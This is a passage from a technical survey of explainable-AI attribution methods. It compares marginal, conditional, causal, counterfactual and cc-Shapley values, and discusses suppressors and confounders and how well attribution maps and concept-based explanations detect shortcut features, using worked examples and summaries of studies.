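Some readers want unused inputs to have a score. Suppose the law forbids a lender to judge applicants by neighbourhood, and the lender's model uses income but not postcode. If incomes differ sharply between neighbourhoods, income can stand in for postcode, and the model may reproduce the pattern the law was meant to prevent. The postcode's marginal score is zero, but its conditional score is not, because postcode helps to predict income and therefore the output. Kumar and colleagues call the dispute over scoring unused inputs the "indirect influence debate" and mention redlining, the refusal of loans to whole districts, as the classic case where an auditor would want to detect a stand-in.

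The conditional score is unreliable for such an audit because it depends on which features the auditor lists. Kumar and colleagues prove this for a feature that duplicates another. Suppose a model approves an application only if A and B are both 1, where A and B are independent and each is 1 half the time. For an approved applicant, A and B each score 3/8. If we add a feature C that always equals B, the score of A rises to 5/12, while B and C get 1/6 each. The model's predictions have not changed, but the score of B has fallen by more than half, and even B and C together score less than B did alone. If B is a protected characteristic and C is a seemingly innocent copy, an honest audit that lists C will report a lower score for B than an equally honest one that omits it.

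A conditional score shows that the postcode predicts the output, but not why. The postcode would be predictive whether neighbourhoods affected incomes, incomes determined where people could afford to live, or family wealth affected both. These possibilities call for different responses from a regulator.

### Three graphs with the same data

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep the idea of intervening but apply it to the features in the world:

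v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

The formula looks like Janzing and colleagues' formula, but the two differ in what the intervention changes. Changing a number as it enters the program leaves the other inputs as they were, while changing the real feature also changes anything that depends on it, and the program receives the new values.

In the household example, the result depends on what x2 stands for. The program is still f = x1, where x1 = 1 means four coats, and x2 always equals x1.

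- **The coats cause x2.** Let x2 = 1 mean that every hook on the coat rack is taken. Hanging bags on the hooks does not bring more coats into the hall, so v({x2}) is ½ and x2 scores 0.
- **x2 causes the coats.** Let x2 = 1 mean that the day is cold. Making the day cold puts four coats in the hall, so v({x2}) is 1 and x2 scores ¼.
- **A common cause.** Let x2 = 1 mean many scarves, with the weather behind both. Adding scarves does not add coats, so v({x2}) is ½ and x2 scores 0.

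The records would be identical in all three cases, so the data cannot determine the score, and the user has to supply the graph.

Causal Shapley values also separate direct from indirect effects. Suppose that the features in S already have their values and feature i comes next, with R now standing for the features after i:

direct effect = E[ f(x_S, x_i, X_R) | do(x_S) ] − E[ f(X) | do(x_S) ]

indirect effect = E[ f(X) | do(x_S, x_i) ] − E[ f(x_S, x_i, X_R) | do(x_S) ]

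The direct effect is the change in the expected prediction when feature i takes its value and the later features keep their previous distribution. The indirect effect is the further change when the later features respond. When cold weather causes the coats, the weather's score of ¼ is entirely indirect, since the program does not use the weather. Marginal Shapley values contain only direct effects.

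Heskes and colleagues prove that the two older methods are special cases of causal Shapley values. Causal values equal marginal ones if all correlation between the features comes from hidden common causes, and they equal conditional ones if the features all affect one another. When the features do not all affect one another, a conditional score can differ from the causal one, as it does in the scarf example. The marginal score can also be justified for any causal graph, but only as an account of the numbers entered into the model.

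Heskes and colleagues tested causal Shapley values on a model that predicts daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from the season, the weather and the general trend. They compared two days in 2012 with almost the same temperature, 10 October (13 °C) and 3 December (13.27 °C), for which the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The temperature was low for October and high for December. Marginal Shapley values gave nearly the same explanation for both days, based on temperature. Causal Shapley values divided the credit between season and temperature and gave the two days different explanations. Heskes and colleagues prefer the causal explanations because psychologists have found that people explain an event by comparing it with what is normal in the circumstances. They had not tested the explanations on users, and they call for studies of whether such explanations meet people's needs.

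The method lets the user sort the features into groups and put the groups in causal order, for example trend, then season, then weather, instead of specifying a complete graph. For each group, the user also states whether its members correlate because of a hidden common cause or because they affect one another. The R and Python package described in *shapr* (2025) requires the same two pieces of information. Heskes and colleagues estimate the necessary distributions from the training data, assuming that the features are jointly normal.

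### Putting causes before effects

An earlier proposal, *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019), keeps the conditional formula but allows unequal weights on the orders in which the features can become known. A user can then admit only those orders in which known causes come before their effects. The scores still add up to the output minus the average output, but two features that contribute equally to every set may get different scores. The method works with very little causal knowledge. A user who knows of a single causal ancestor can put it first and weight all orders of the remaining features equally, as the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) points out.

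In the household, if cold weather causes the coats, the weather always comes first and gets the whole credit of ½. The coats get nothing, although they are the only input the program uses. This may suit someone who wants the root cause, but it would badly mislead an engineer looking for a fault in the program. If a common cause links coats and scarves, neither has to come first, and the scarves get the same ¼ as under the conditional method. Heskes and colleagues object that this credits the scarves with an effect they do not have.

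The conditional score of x2 is ¼, the average of its two asymmetric scores, which are 0 if the coats cause x2 and ½ if x2 causes the coats. Rozenfeld shows that this holds for any two features, and concludes that the conditional method treats correlation as causation in both directions at once and is fundamentally unsound. This is a strong objection to reading the scores as causal effects, but it does not apply to the more modest reading that they measure how much each value helps to predict the output.

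The scores can change abruptly with small changes in the assumed graph. Heskes and colleagues consider a program that returns 1 if exactly one of two independent binary inputs is 1. When the output is 1, each input scores ¼. Adding an arrow of zero strength from x1 to x2 changes neither the data nor the program, but the asymmetric scores jump to 0 for x1 and ½ for x2. Causal Shapley values with equal weights do not change.

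### Outcomes that no one can compute

All these methods explain the output of a program that anyone with access can run again. Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, consider outcomes that come from the world instead. A video streaming company wants to know how much sales calls, discounts, reported bugs and other factors contribute to keeping customers. It cannot rerun last year with fewer bugs. Their do-Shapley values use the same formula as causal Shapley values, with the real outcome Y in place of the model's output:

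v(S) = E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ]

Janzing and Blöbaum, who had defended the marginal method for explaining programs, are among the co-authors. The two positions are compatible because the marginal method explains an algorithm's output, while the other method explains an event in the world.

Jung and colleagues prove that do-Shapley values are the only scores with four properties. The scores add up to the total effect, a variable with no effect gets zero, variables with equal effects get equal scores, and the scores of any group come as close as possible, by weighted least squares, to the effect of setting the whole group.

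Without a program to run, the effect of every intervention has to be worked out from records, and hidden common causes may make this impossible. If dissatisfied customers report more bugs and cancel more often, the records alone may not show how many would have stayed had there been fewer bugs. An effect is identifiable if the causal graph and the observational data together determine it. Jung and colleagues prove that do-Shapley values are identifiable if no variable is linked to one it directly affects through a hidden common cause or a chain of such links. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, prove that it is enough to check interventions on one variable at a time, so 20 variables require 20 checks instead of more than a million.

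Newer methods also need less computation. If discounts affect loyalty only through monthly usage, then changing the discount while usage is held fixed has no effect on loyalty. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita and colleagues, 2025) uses such redundancies to avoid repeating calculations. Witter and colleagues group together all the interventions that must have the same result and calculate each group once. For d variables, the number of groups ranges from d to 2^d, depending on the graph, and it was typically well below the maximum in the graphs they learned from real datasets. With either method, the attributions can be wrong if the graph is wrong, even when the calculation is exact.

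### What would have happened in this case

Interventional averages describe a population, and one person's case can differ from them. Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, give the example of Alice, who had a flu shot and caught the flu anyway. In their model, 90% of people catch the flu only if they have not had the shot, 9% never catch it, and 1% catch it either way. One person in ten gets the shot. The risk of flu is 1% with the shot and 82% on average across the population, so the do-Shapley value of the shot is 0.01 − 0.82 = −0.81. But since Alice caught the flu despite the shot, she must belong to the 1% for whom it makes no difference.

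Their counterfactual Shapley values use what Alice's outcome reveals about her. Let u be her exogenous setting, meaning the values of all the outside factors in the causal model, and let u′ be the setting of a randomly chosen person. The effect of a set of variables Z is

Y(u) − Y_Z(u′)(u)

This is Alice's actual outcome minus the outcome she would have had if the variables in Z had taken the other person's values. The method averages this difference over all u′ and over every u that fits the facts about Alice, then divides the effect among the variables in the usual Shapley way, and the shot gets a score of zero.

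The distinction also matters for inputs to a model. In another of their examples, a student's result in a class depends only on the exam score, and students with good study habits always sleep well before the exam. Better sleep would help some students with poor habits but none with good ones. A student who slept well must have good habits, so her sleep contributed nothing to her result. Its counterfactual score is therefore zero, but its interventional score is 1/8 because that score includes the effect of sleep on other students. For the numbers entered into a program, however, counterfactual scores equal marginal ones, because entered numbers do not affect one another and no outside factors remain.

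Lee and colleagues also tested the scores on images of handwritten digits whose colour correlates with the digit. One classifier used the colours and the other converted every image to grey first. Conditional scores were the same for both classifiers. Interventional scores for the hue were correctly zero for the grey classifier, but for the colour classifier they were non-zero even when the digit was a 0. The 0s in this dataset are white, so changing the hue does not change the image. The counterfactual method produced ranges that included zero in these cases. Lee and colleagues built the causal model that generated the images, so the experiment shows that the scores work when the causal model is correct. It does not test whether anyone can find the correct causal model.

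The main obstacle to using counterfactual Shapley values is determining them. Lee and colleagues prove that, for binary variables, observational data alone provide no information about these values. Experiments may not be enough either. Suppose an investor tosses a coin to decide whether to buy a stock or bet against it, and makes a profit. In one possible case, the opposite decision would have produced a loss. In another, the profit depends only on a second coin, unrelated to the stock. Either decision leads to a profit half the time in both cases, so no experiment on the decision can distinguish them, yet the decision's counterfactual score is ½ in the first case and 0 in the second. Lee and colleagues therefore calculate the range of scores consistent with the data and an assumed causal graph.

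For f = x1 at (1, 1) in the household, the table gives each method's score for x2 and the causal knowledge the method requires. The last two rows treat the forecast as the outcome.

| Method | Coats cause x2 | x2 causes coats | Common cause | Causal knowledge required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 0 | 0 | None about the world |
| Conditional | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | None, but the joint distribution of the features |
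| Asymmetric | 0 | ½ | ¼ | Some of the causal order |
| Causal | 0 | ¼ | 0 | A partial order, and the reason for correlation within each group |
| do-Shapley | 0 | ¼ | 0 | A graph that includes hidden common causes, with identifiable effects |
| Counterfactual | 0 | ¼ | 0 | The full causal model for an exact score, or a graph and data for a range |

### When a model's response reveals a cause in the world

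Scientists often hope to learn about the world by changing a model's inputs. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, ask when this works. For a binary feature, they change its value from 0 to 1 in every case, keep the other features as they are, and average the change in the predicted probability. They prove that this average differs from zero exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the real outcome, provided that four conditions hold:

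- the data include every variable in the system;
- no feature is an effect of the outcome;
- the model reproduces the true probability of the outcome for each combination of features;
- every statistical independence in the data reflects the causal graph, a condition called faithfulness.

Faithfulness excludes cases such as an output equal to the product of w1 and w2, where each input affects the output but is statistically independent of it. The condition that no feature is an effect of the outcome requires the least knowledge, since an expert only has to say which features come before the outcome, not how they affect one another. A doctor's flu model that uses sneezing as a feature violates this condition, because sneezing is an effect of the flu.

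Data rarely include every direct cause of an outcome. Cheng and colleagues conclude that no causal interpretation is possible if a direct cause is missing and none of its own direct causes or effects is recorded. If one of these is recorded, the model's response can reveal it, but can also pick out features that are not even proxies for a cause. Some of these false positives affect the prediction but are independent of the outcome, so an independence test can remove them. Others remain when the model includes a collider, a common effect of two hidden variables, because including it makes those variables statistically dependent. These remaining false positives were rare in experiments on partly simulated data. Colliders also help to explain suppressors, which are inputs that improve a prediction without being informative themselves.

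Readers may not expect that Cheng and colleagues count a proxy, meaning a direct effect of a hidden cause, as a correctly identified feature. If the household's records omit the weather, which drives the gas use, the program has to rely on the coats, and the forecast responds strongly to them. Under the theorem, the coats count as an acceptable substitute for the weather. That is useful to someone who wants to know whether the program has picked up a real mechanism, but moving the coats to the attic would not change the gas bill.

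## Confounders and suppressors in the training data

Training adjusts a model to predict past cases as accurately as possible. It does not distinguish between causes of the target (the real quantity that the output should match), effects of the target, and things that merely accompany it. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a mutation that raises the risk of a disease and an anatomical change that the disease produces. A model can use either, or a feature that shares a hidden cause with the disease, equally well.

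Miners spend years on their knees, so arthritis of the knee is common in mining towns. Suppose the hospital in one such town prints its name in the corner of every X-ray, and a network learns to detect arthritis from X-rays taken there and elsewhere. Living in the town is a confounder because it both raises the risk of arthritis and puts the tag on the X-ray. The tag predicts arthritis but does not cause it, and a network that relies on the tag will do worse at hospitals that don't use it. In a real case cited in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), a network for detecting hip fractures relied on the type of scanner.

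### An input that only removes noise

A model can also come to rely on a variable that has no connection with the target. Suppose a vet weighs nervous dogs by asking their owners to hold them on the scales. Let y be the dog's weight and d the owner's. The scales show x1 = y + d, and the owner's own weight, measured separately, is x2 = d. The best model is

f = x1 − x2 = (y + d) − d = y

and it is always right. Suppose also that heavy and light owners have the same mix of dogs. Then x2 by itself says nothing about the dog, but the model needs it to remove the owner from the reading, which makes x2 a suppressor.

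The reading on the scales is a collider because both the dog's weight and the owner's weight affect it. The two weights are independent, but they become dependent once the reading is known to be 95 kg, because a heavier owner must then be holding a lighter dog.

Suppose the average dog weighs 20 kg and the average owner 70 kg, so the average reading is 90 kg. An 80 kg owner holds a 15 kg dog, giving a reading of 95 kg. The marginal Shapley values, each a coefficient times a distance from the average, are +5 for the reading and −10 for the owner's weight. They correctly add up to −5, since the dog is 5 kg lighter than average. But the owner's weight has the score with the larger magnitude even though it is independent of the dog's weight, so a reader might wrongly conclude that heavier owners tend to have lighter dogs.

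Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) analyse a noisier version in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. The target is 1 or −1, and only the first input contains it. Both inputs contain noise, with standard deviations s1 and s2 and correlation c. The best linear model weights the inputs in the ratio 1 to −c·s1/s2, so it uses the second input whenever the two noise terms are correlated.

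Suppressors also occur in medicine. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) describe a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a good model has to correct for the patient's age, which makes age a suppressor.

### Whether a suppressor deserves a score

Haufe and colleagues argue that an attribution method should not call a suppressor important. They require what they call the statistical association property:

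xj is important ⇒ xj and y are statistically dependent

The owner's weight fails this test. LIME, integrated gradients, counterfactual explanations and both the marginal and conditional forms of SHAP can all give importance to inputs that fail it. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found the same for several other methods in simulations. It also cautions that the effect of suppressors on explanations in practice is hard to estimate and may differ widely between fields.

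The argument for the requirement is based on how people use the scores. A doctor who compares them with medical knowledge may reject a good model because age has a high score. A scientist looking for unknown risk factors may investigate age as a possible one. The usual check on an attribution removes the highest-scored inputs and measures how much worse the predictions become. It does not catch the error, because removing the owner's weight makes the predictions much worse.

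The opposing view is that the score is correct because the model does use x2. If the vet enters 70 kg for the owner instead of 80 kg, the prediction rises from 15 kg to 25 kg. The score of −10 is exactly right by the standard Janzing and colleagues used in their experiment. Sarpong and Commey likewise define attribution narrowly, as dividing a single prediction among the features, and treat causal analysis as a separate task.

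Haufe and colleagues concede that most methods aim to find the features a model uses, but they question what "using" a feature means in such a case. If the owner puts on a 10 kg rucksack before both weighings, both numbers rise by 10 and the prediction stays the same. Changing only the number entered for the owner's weight would change the prediction, but changing the weight itself does not, so the two sides are describing different interventions.

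The requirement is a sound warning against drawing conclusions about the target. It would do harm as a rule for what may count as important to the model, because a vet who saw a score of zero for the owner's weight would have no reason to check the scales that measured it. The rule is also too strict about the target, since it rejects both inputs of the product w1·w2, even though together they determine the output.

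A reader cannot tell from either −10 or zero what role the input plays. The formula x1 − x2 also gives the change in a bank balance, with deposits as x1 and withdrawals as x2. If deposits and withdrawals are independent, withdrawals are informative by themselves, since large withdrawals tend to go with a falling balance. Withdrawals ten units above average get the same −10 as the owner's weight, although withdrawals are evidence about the target and the owner's weight is a correction. Haufe and colleagues point out that the same model weights can have completely different interpretations when the dependencies between the features differ.

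The difference matters most for protected characteristics. Suppose an aptitude test gives men five points more than equally able women. A model that predicts job performance from the test and the applicant's sex will learn to subtract five points from the men's results. This removes a bias in the test, but the attribution score for sex looks like evidence of discrimination. An attribution score of zero for sex would hide the correction.

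The requirement does not exclude confounded features. The hospital tag meets it because the tag is associated with arthritis. Haufe and colleagues present the property as necessary but not sufficient for their purposes, and leave experts to judge whether an associated feature is a cause, an effect or a shortcut.

The Pattern method, which Haufe and others proposed in 2014, is a simple way to meet the requirement for linear models. It scores each input by its covariance with the model's output. In the vet's case, the output equals the dog's weight, so the owner's weight gets zero and the reading gets a positive score. But because Pattern scores inputs one at a time, it would also give zero to both inputs of w1·w2.

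### Shapley values with an intervened context

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, try to reject suppressors without ignoring interactions. Their example is a blood test for diabetes. The patient was supposed to skip breakfast but ate C grams of carbohydrate, and the measured glucose is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U

Here Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 if not, and U is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. Diabetes affects 15% of patients. Carbohydrate averages 60 g with a standard deviation of 25 g and is unrelated to diabetes. Glucose is a collider because breakfast and diabetes both raise it.

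Consider a patient with C = 100 and G = 135. The equation and the distributions give these probabilities of diabetes:

| What is known | Probability of diabetes |
|---|---|
| nothing | 15% |
| breakfast | 15% |
| glucose | 37% |
| both | 0.3% |

A glucose reading of 135 raises suspicion of diabetes until one learns that the patient ate 100 g of carbohydrate at breakfast, after which a healthy patient would average 125 and a diabetic one 165. Breakfast changes the predicted probability of diabetes by 0 if it becomes known first and by −36.6 percentage points if it becomes known second, so its ordinary Shapley value is the average, −18.3. Glucose changes the probability by +21.9 points if known first and −14.7 if known second, so its Shapley value is +3.6. A reader who took these scores at face value would conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

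The remedy is to treat the feature under study and its context differently. One observes the feature but sets the context by intervention. For a feature Xj and a set S of other features, the importance is

I(Xj, S) = E[ Y | Xj, do(S) ] − E[ Y | do(S) ]

and the cc-Shapley value ("cc" for causal context) averages this over all sets S with the usual Shapley weights.

Scoring breakfast with glucose as context means forcing the patient's glucose to 135, as a doctor could with a drip. Glucose then no longer depends on what the patient ate or whether the patient is ill, so learning about the breakfast leaves the probability of diabetes at 15%. Breakfast has zero importance in this context, as it did with no context, so its cc-Shapley value is zero. Scoring glucose with breakfast as context means forcing the breakfast to be 100 g. Nothing in the causal graph affects breakfast, so forcing it gives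 the same result as observing it, and glucose keeps its score of +3.6.

The new scores no longer satisfy the completeness axiom. Martin and Haufe acknowledge this and say that the axiom depends on treating features equally, which the method has to give up. The scores explain this patient's prediction poorly, because the probability falls from 15% to 0.3%, yet the only non-zero score is positive. An explanation of why the test cleared the patient has to mention the breakfast, which now scores zero. The method is better suited to finding out which features carry information about diabetes in general, and Martin and Haufe define it for the target itself instead of for one trained model.

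Martin and Haufe's main theorem is that a feature's cc-Shapley value is zero if every path between the feature and the target is blocked before any variable is observed. A path is a chain of arrows in the causal graph, pointing in any direction, that connects two variables. It can carry a statistical association unless something blocks it. A collider on the path blocks it unless the collider or one of its effects is observed. Observing glucose therefore opens the path from breakfast to diabetes. Forcing glucose to a value cannot open that path, because it deletes the arrows that point into glucose.

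If the graph is also faithful, cc-Shapley assigns zero to every feature that is independent of the target, so it satisfies the association requirement. The product w1·w2 violates faithfulness. When both inputs are 1, each gets a cc-Shapley value of ½, which is a better answer than the zero required for association.

Earlier causal variants do not solve the problem. Do-Shapley values are also computed by intervening on the feature itself, so glucose and breakfast would both score zero, since neither causes diabetes in this example. Causal Shapley values, which explain the model's output, still give breakfast a negative score.

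Martin and Haufe generated 3,000 random linear causal models with eight features. In each, they measured how strongly X1 predicted the target alone, with X2 observed, and with X2 set by intervention. Where X2 acted mainly as a collider, observing it usually changed X1's coefficient greatly, while intervening on it made almost no difference. In a second invented diabetes example, ordinary Shapley values made a high body mass index look protective, but cc-Shapley values did not.

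Another test used real measurements of eight proteins in cells, with the level of one protein as the target. Ordinary Shapley values were negative for many high readings of the protein P38, contrary to its simple association with the target. The cc-Shapley values came closer to that association. This is weak support for cc-Shapley, because nobody knows the correct scores for these data and the method tends towards the simple association by design.

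The method requires the causal graph. In the linear experiment, an algorithm could recover it from the data because the noise was not normally distributed. The protein graph came from earlier research. Martin and Haufe say that finding a valid graph often takes expert knowledge, and they also assume that there are no hidden common causes. The number of contexts doubles with every added feature, and each context requires fitting new models. Images are also difficult because a given pixel has no fixed meaning from one picture to the next.

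An imperfect causal graph may still be useful. In *Improving Local Explainability by Learning Causal Graphs from Data*, Roos et al. (2026) learn a set of graphs that fit the data equally well and use it to compute causal Shapley values. In most of their settings, these scores were closer on average to the true causal Shapley values than marginal or conditional scores were, even when the learned set of graphs was wrong. But in the glucose example, even the true causal Shapley values would attribute the prediction to the breakfast.

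### Finding a shortcut without a warning

Engineers often use attributions to look for shortcuts such as the hospital tag. The impossibility theorem for spurious features rules out a guarantee of success but gives little information about how well people do in practice. Adebayo and colleagues consider an engineer who receives a finished arthritis detector and does not know that it relies on a tag. They built faulty models of this kind for X-rays of hands and knees and for photographs of dogs by adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to images it had assigned to other classes switched more than 85% of them to the marked class, and as normal if it switched less than 10%.

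They then compared attribution maps using an index of visual similarity, on which identical images score 1 and unrelated ones close to 0. These are the results for four attribution methods on hand X-rays with the tag:

- When the faulty model received images with the tag, its maps had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map that marks only the tag. The methods did find the tag.
- When the normal model received the same images, its maps still had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to that ideal map, although the model did not rely on the tag.
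- When both models received images without the tag, their maps had a similarity to each other of 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for the fourth.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the last comparison that the maps would not alert an engineer who has only untagged images. The scores of 0.2 to 0.4 support this less clearly, since their own rule of thumb treats that range as only weak similarity. Still, a difference between the maps helps only someone who has a normal model for comparison, and it does not identify the fault. The methods struggled with the blurred background even on images that contained it.

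Their study with 200 people is more direct evidence. Participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Without a warning about spurious signals, the median rating of the faulty model was 4 with no explanation and 3 with attribution maps. The maps made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. With a warning, the median for attribution maps was still 3. The only group to reject the faulty model, with a median of 2, had received a warning and saw scores for named concepts instead of maps.

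Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, found that the similarity measure is hard to interpret. Maps of pure noise scored 0.965 when compared with the ideal map, where a perfect method scores 1. They replaced the human user with a second network. For each of three artificial signals, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not, using pictures of simple shapes. The second network learned to tell from an attribution map which kind of model it came from.

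On maps from 60 unseen models, the second network was right 80% of the time for a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise, compared with 50% for guessing. For images of the marked class without the signal, it was right 84% to 90% of the time. The maps therefore contain traces of a shortcut even when the shortcut is not in the picture, though Cardozo and colleagues think that people often cannot see them. However, the second network was trained on labelled examples of the shortcut it had to detect, and an engineer checking for an unknown shortcut has no such examples.

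### Informative and uninformative watermarks

Much of the confidence that attributions can reveal shortcuts comes from a 2019 study of a network that distinguished horses from cars. One attribution method highlighted a photographer's watermark in the images. The watermark was more common in one class, and the researchers inferred from the highlighting that the network relied on it. Clark and colleagues asked whether the method would have highlighted the watermark anyway.

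The experiment used three versions of a set of 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the balanced version, half of the dogs and half of the cats had the watermark, so its presence carried no information about the animal. A network might still use it as a suppressor to recover the picture underneath. The third version had no watermarks.

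The networks trained on the confounded version learned the shortcut. Clark and colleagues measured performance as the probability that a network rates a random dog photograph as more dog-like than a random cat photograph. For the networks trained on the confounded version, this probability fell from 0.92 on confounded test images to 0.79 on balanced ones. Networks trained on the balanced version stayed at about 0.89 on all three test sets.

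The attributions hardly reflected this difference. For five methods, including integrated gradients and a version of SHAP, Clark and colleagues divided the average importance of the pixels in the watermarked area by the average for the whole image. The ratio was around 2 when the watermark was present and around 1 for the same photographs without it, regardless of the training data. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, while training on confounded rather than balanced images explained 2% to 3%. The ratio was highest for networks trained without any watermarked images.

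A simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network, produced a similar pattern. Clark and colleagues also reversed the coding of brightness, so that high numbers meant dark pixels. The pictures were the same, but two of the methods now gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was there. In a second study, on photographs of animals and vehicles, four of the five methods gave more importance to lightness in brightened images and less in darkened ones, whatever the network had learned. They conclude that the attributions depend mostly on how much something stands out in the test image.

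Some of these findings have less troubling explanations. Networks trained without watermarks did worse on images that had them, with performance falling from 0.90 to 0.87 on the balanced set. The watermark therefore affected their outputs, and a high score for it is not necessarily wrong. The effect of reversing the brightness may come partly from the baseline, since an all-zero baseline is black in one coding and white in the other. Clark and colleagues tested only one type of network, with default settings. They also ignored the signs of the scores, which might have shown the watermark pushing the confounded networks towards "dog".

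The maps barely differed between a network that fails when the watermark stops being informative and one that does not, so they don't help an engineer decide whether a highlighted watermark is a shortcut. The experimenters exposed the shortcut by testing the networks on photographs with the watermarks redistributed, but they could do this only because they already knew which feature to change.

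## Explanations in concepts or internal components that leave something out

A list of concepts, such as "long beak" or "fluid around the lung", may omit a cause of the output, and so may a list of a network's internal parts. The explanation can then wrongly attribute the missing cause's effect to an item on the list.

Suppose a network sorts photographs of birds into waders and others, and responds only to water in the picture. An analyst who doesn't know this has labels for one concept, the length of the beak, in 100 photographs:

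| | Long beak | Short beak |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 40 | 10 |
| No water | 10 | 40 |

The network labels every photograph with water "wader" and never uses that label for the others, whatever the bird's beak. It still labels 80% of the long-beaked birds "wader" and 20% of the short-beaked ones, because the species, a confounder, determines both the beak and, through the bird's habitat, the presence of water. An analyst who had recorded the water could compare long-beaked and short-beaked birds separately in photographs with and without it. This analyst did not record it, and so has strong evidence for a concept that the network ignores.

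### Learning a causal graph over the concepts

Sani and colleagues try to detect such cases using only concept labels and the network's outputs, so an auditor can use their method on a company's model without seeing inside it. They use an existing algorithm, FCI, which starts with a line between every pair of variables, including the output. It removes the line between two variables if they are independent when some of the others are held fixed, then works out as many arrowheads as it can from the remaining dependences. The only causal knowledge they supply is that the output does not cause the concepts.

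Sani and colleagues tested the idea on 5,000 simulated pictures containing horizontal bars, vertical bars, circles and rectangles. A simulated person responded to some of the pictures, and only vertical bars and circles made a response more likely. A network learned to predict the responses with 81% accuracy. Circles and horizontal bars also made rectangles more likely, so rectangles were correlated with responses but did not affect them. The researchers then left circles off the list of concepts, as a careless expert might. FCI marked the vertical bar as a possible cause of the output. It connected the rectangle to the output with a double-headed arrow, which indicates an unmeasured common cause.

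The horizontal bars make this possible. If rectangles affected the output, horizontal bars would too, by making rectangles more likely. But among pictures with a vertical bar, the presence of a horizontal bar doesn't help predict the output. It helps only among pictures with both a vertical bar and a rectangle, because a rectangle without a horizontal bar is more likely to come with a circle. The rectangle must therefore be a collider, a common effect of the horizontal bar and something else linked to the output. The graph shows that the list is missing a cause, but it doesn't identify that cause as a circle.

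The real images gave less definite results. One network sorted 3,538 photographs into nine groups of birds with 87% accuracy. Sani and colleagues ran FCI on 50 resampled versions of the data with 26 labelled attributes, and wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape were most often identified as causes or possible causes. Another network detected pneumonia in chest X-rays with 75% accuracy. Of the seven findings tested, the stable candidate causes were fluid around the lung, collapsed lung tissue and infiltration, all of which doctors associate with pneumonia. But the arrows from these three findings sometimes did not rule out a hidden common cause. The seven findings did not include image quality or scanner settings, so the analysis could not check whether the network responded to blur.

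LIME and SHAP, applied to the same networks, highlighted parts of the bird or large areas of the lung. They could not separate wing shape from wing pattern, since both occupy the same pixels. Concepts have the advantage of separating the two, but the graph describes what drives the output across many images, while an attribution is meant to explain a single prediction.

The results for real images are also hard to check, because nobody knows the true graph. Sani and colleagues say they have no expertise in birds or lungs, so the plausibility of the findings is weak evidence that they are correct. The method also assumes faithfulness, so it would miss both inputs of the product w1·w2.

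Another approach is to clean the concept labels. Suppose annotators are more likely to call a beak long when the bird stands in water. The label then contains information about the background, and an explanation that relies on it will mix beak length with background. *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis* (Bahadori and Heckerman, 2020) uses a two-stage regression borrowed from economics. The first stage predicts each concept from the image's class, which removes whatever varies between images of the same class. The second stage uses the predicted values in place of the original labels.

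The class is used as an instrument, a variable that is related to the concept but not to the confounder. This works if annotators are influenced by the light or the camera angle, provided these vary in the same way for every species. It does not work for the waders, because species that live near water appear against water in most of their photographs. Averaging over a species would leave the background's influence in the cleaned label.

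### Changing one concept in the image

If the analyst can edit the photographs, the confounding disappears. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept C on a classifier f as

CaCE = E[ f(I) | do(C = 1) ] − E[ f(I) | do(C = 0) ]

where I is the image. For the wader network, one lengthens every beak in the 100 photographs and then shortens every beak. Half of the pictures contain water either way, so the effect is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

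Goyal and colleagues compared this measure with TCAV, which finds a direction in a network's internal activations for a concept. TCAV reports the share of images for which a small push in that direction would raise the score of a class. They trained networks to tell horizontal red or green bars from vertical ones. When the colours were balanced, both methods gave colour a score of zero. In another dataset, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. The network still learned to ignore colour, and repainting a bar did not change its answer, so the causal effect remained zero, but TCAV gave colour the maximum score of 1.0.

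The experimenters could repaint the bars because they had drawn them. It is much harder to make a doctor in a photograph female without changing the clothes or posture. Goyal and colleagues propose training a generative model to produce an image from a list of concepts, then changing one item on the list. But the generator learns from the same correlated data. If it adds water whenever it lengthens a beak, the water will raise the wader network's output, and the method will still attribute the increase to the beak. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge this danger and expect the generator to reduce confounding but not eliminate it.

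Some concepts cannot be changed alone even in principle, for instance when two exclude each other. The effect is also an average over images, so opposite effects in different images can cancel, as they do in w1·w2.

In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to single predictions. They treat an image as determined by the listed concepts, z, and everything else, w. To explain a prediction, they hold w fixed, change a concept, and let the change affect other concepts according to a causal graph. A generator produces the altered image, and the classifier labels it. The score is the probability that the label changes, a version of what Pearl calls the probability of sufficiency.

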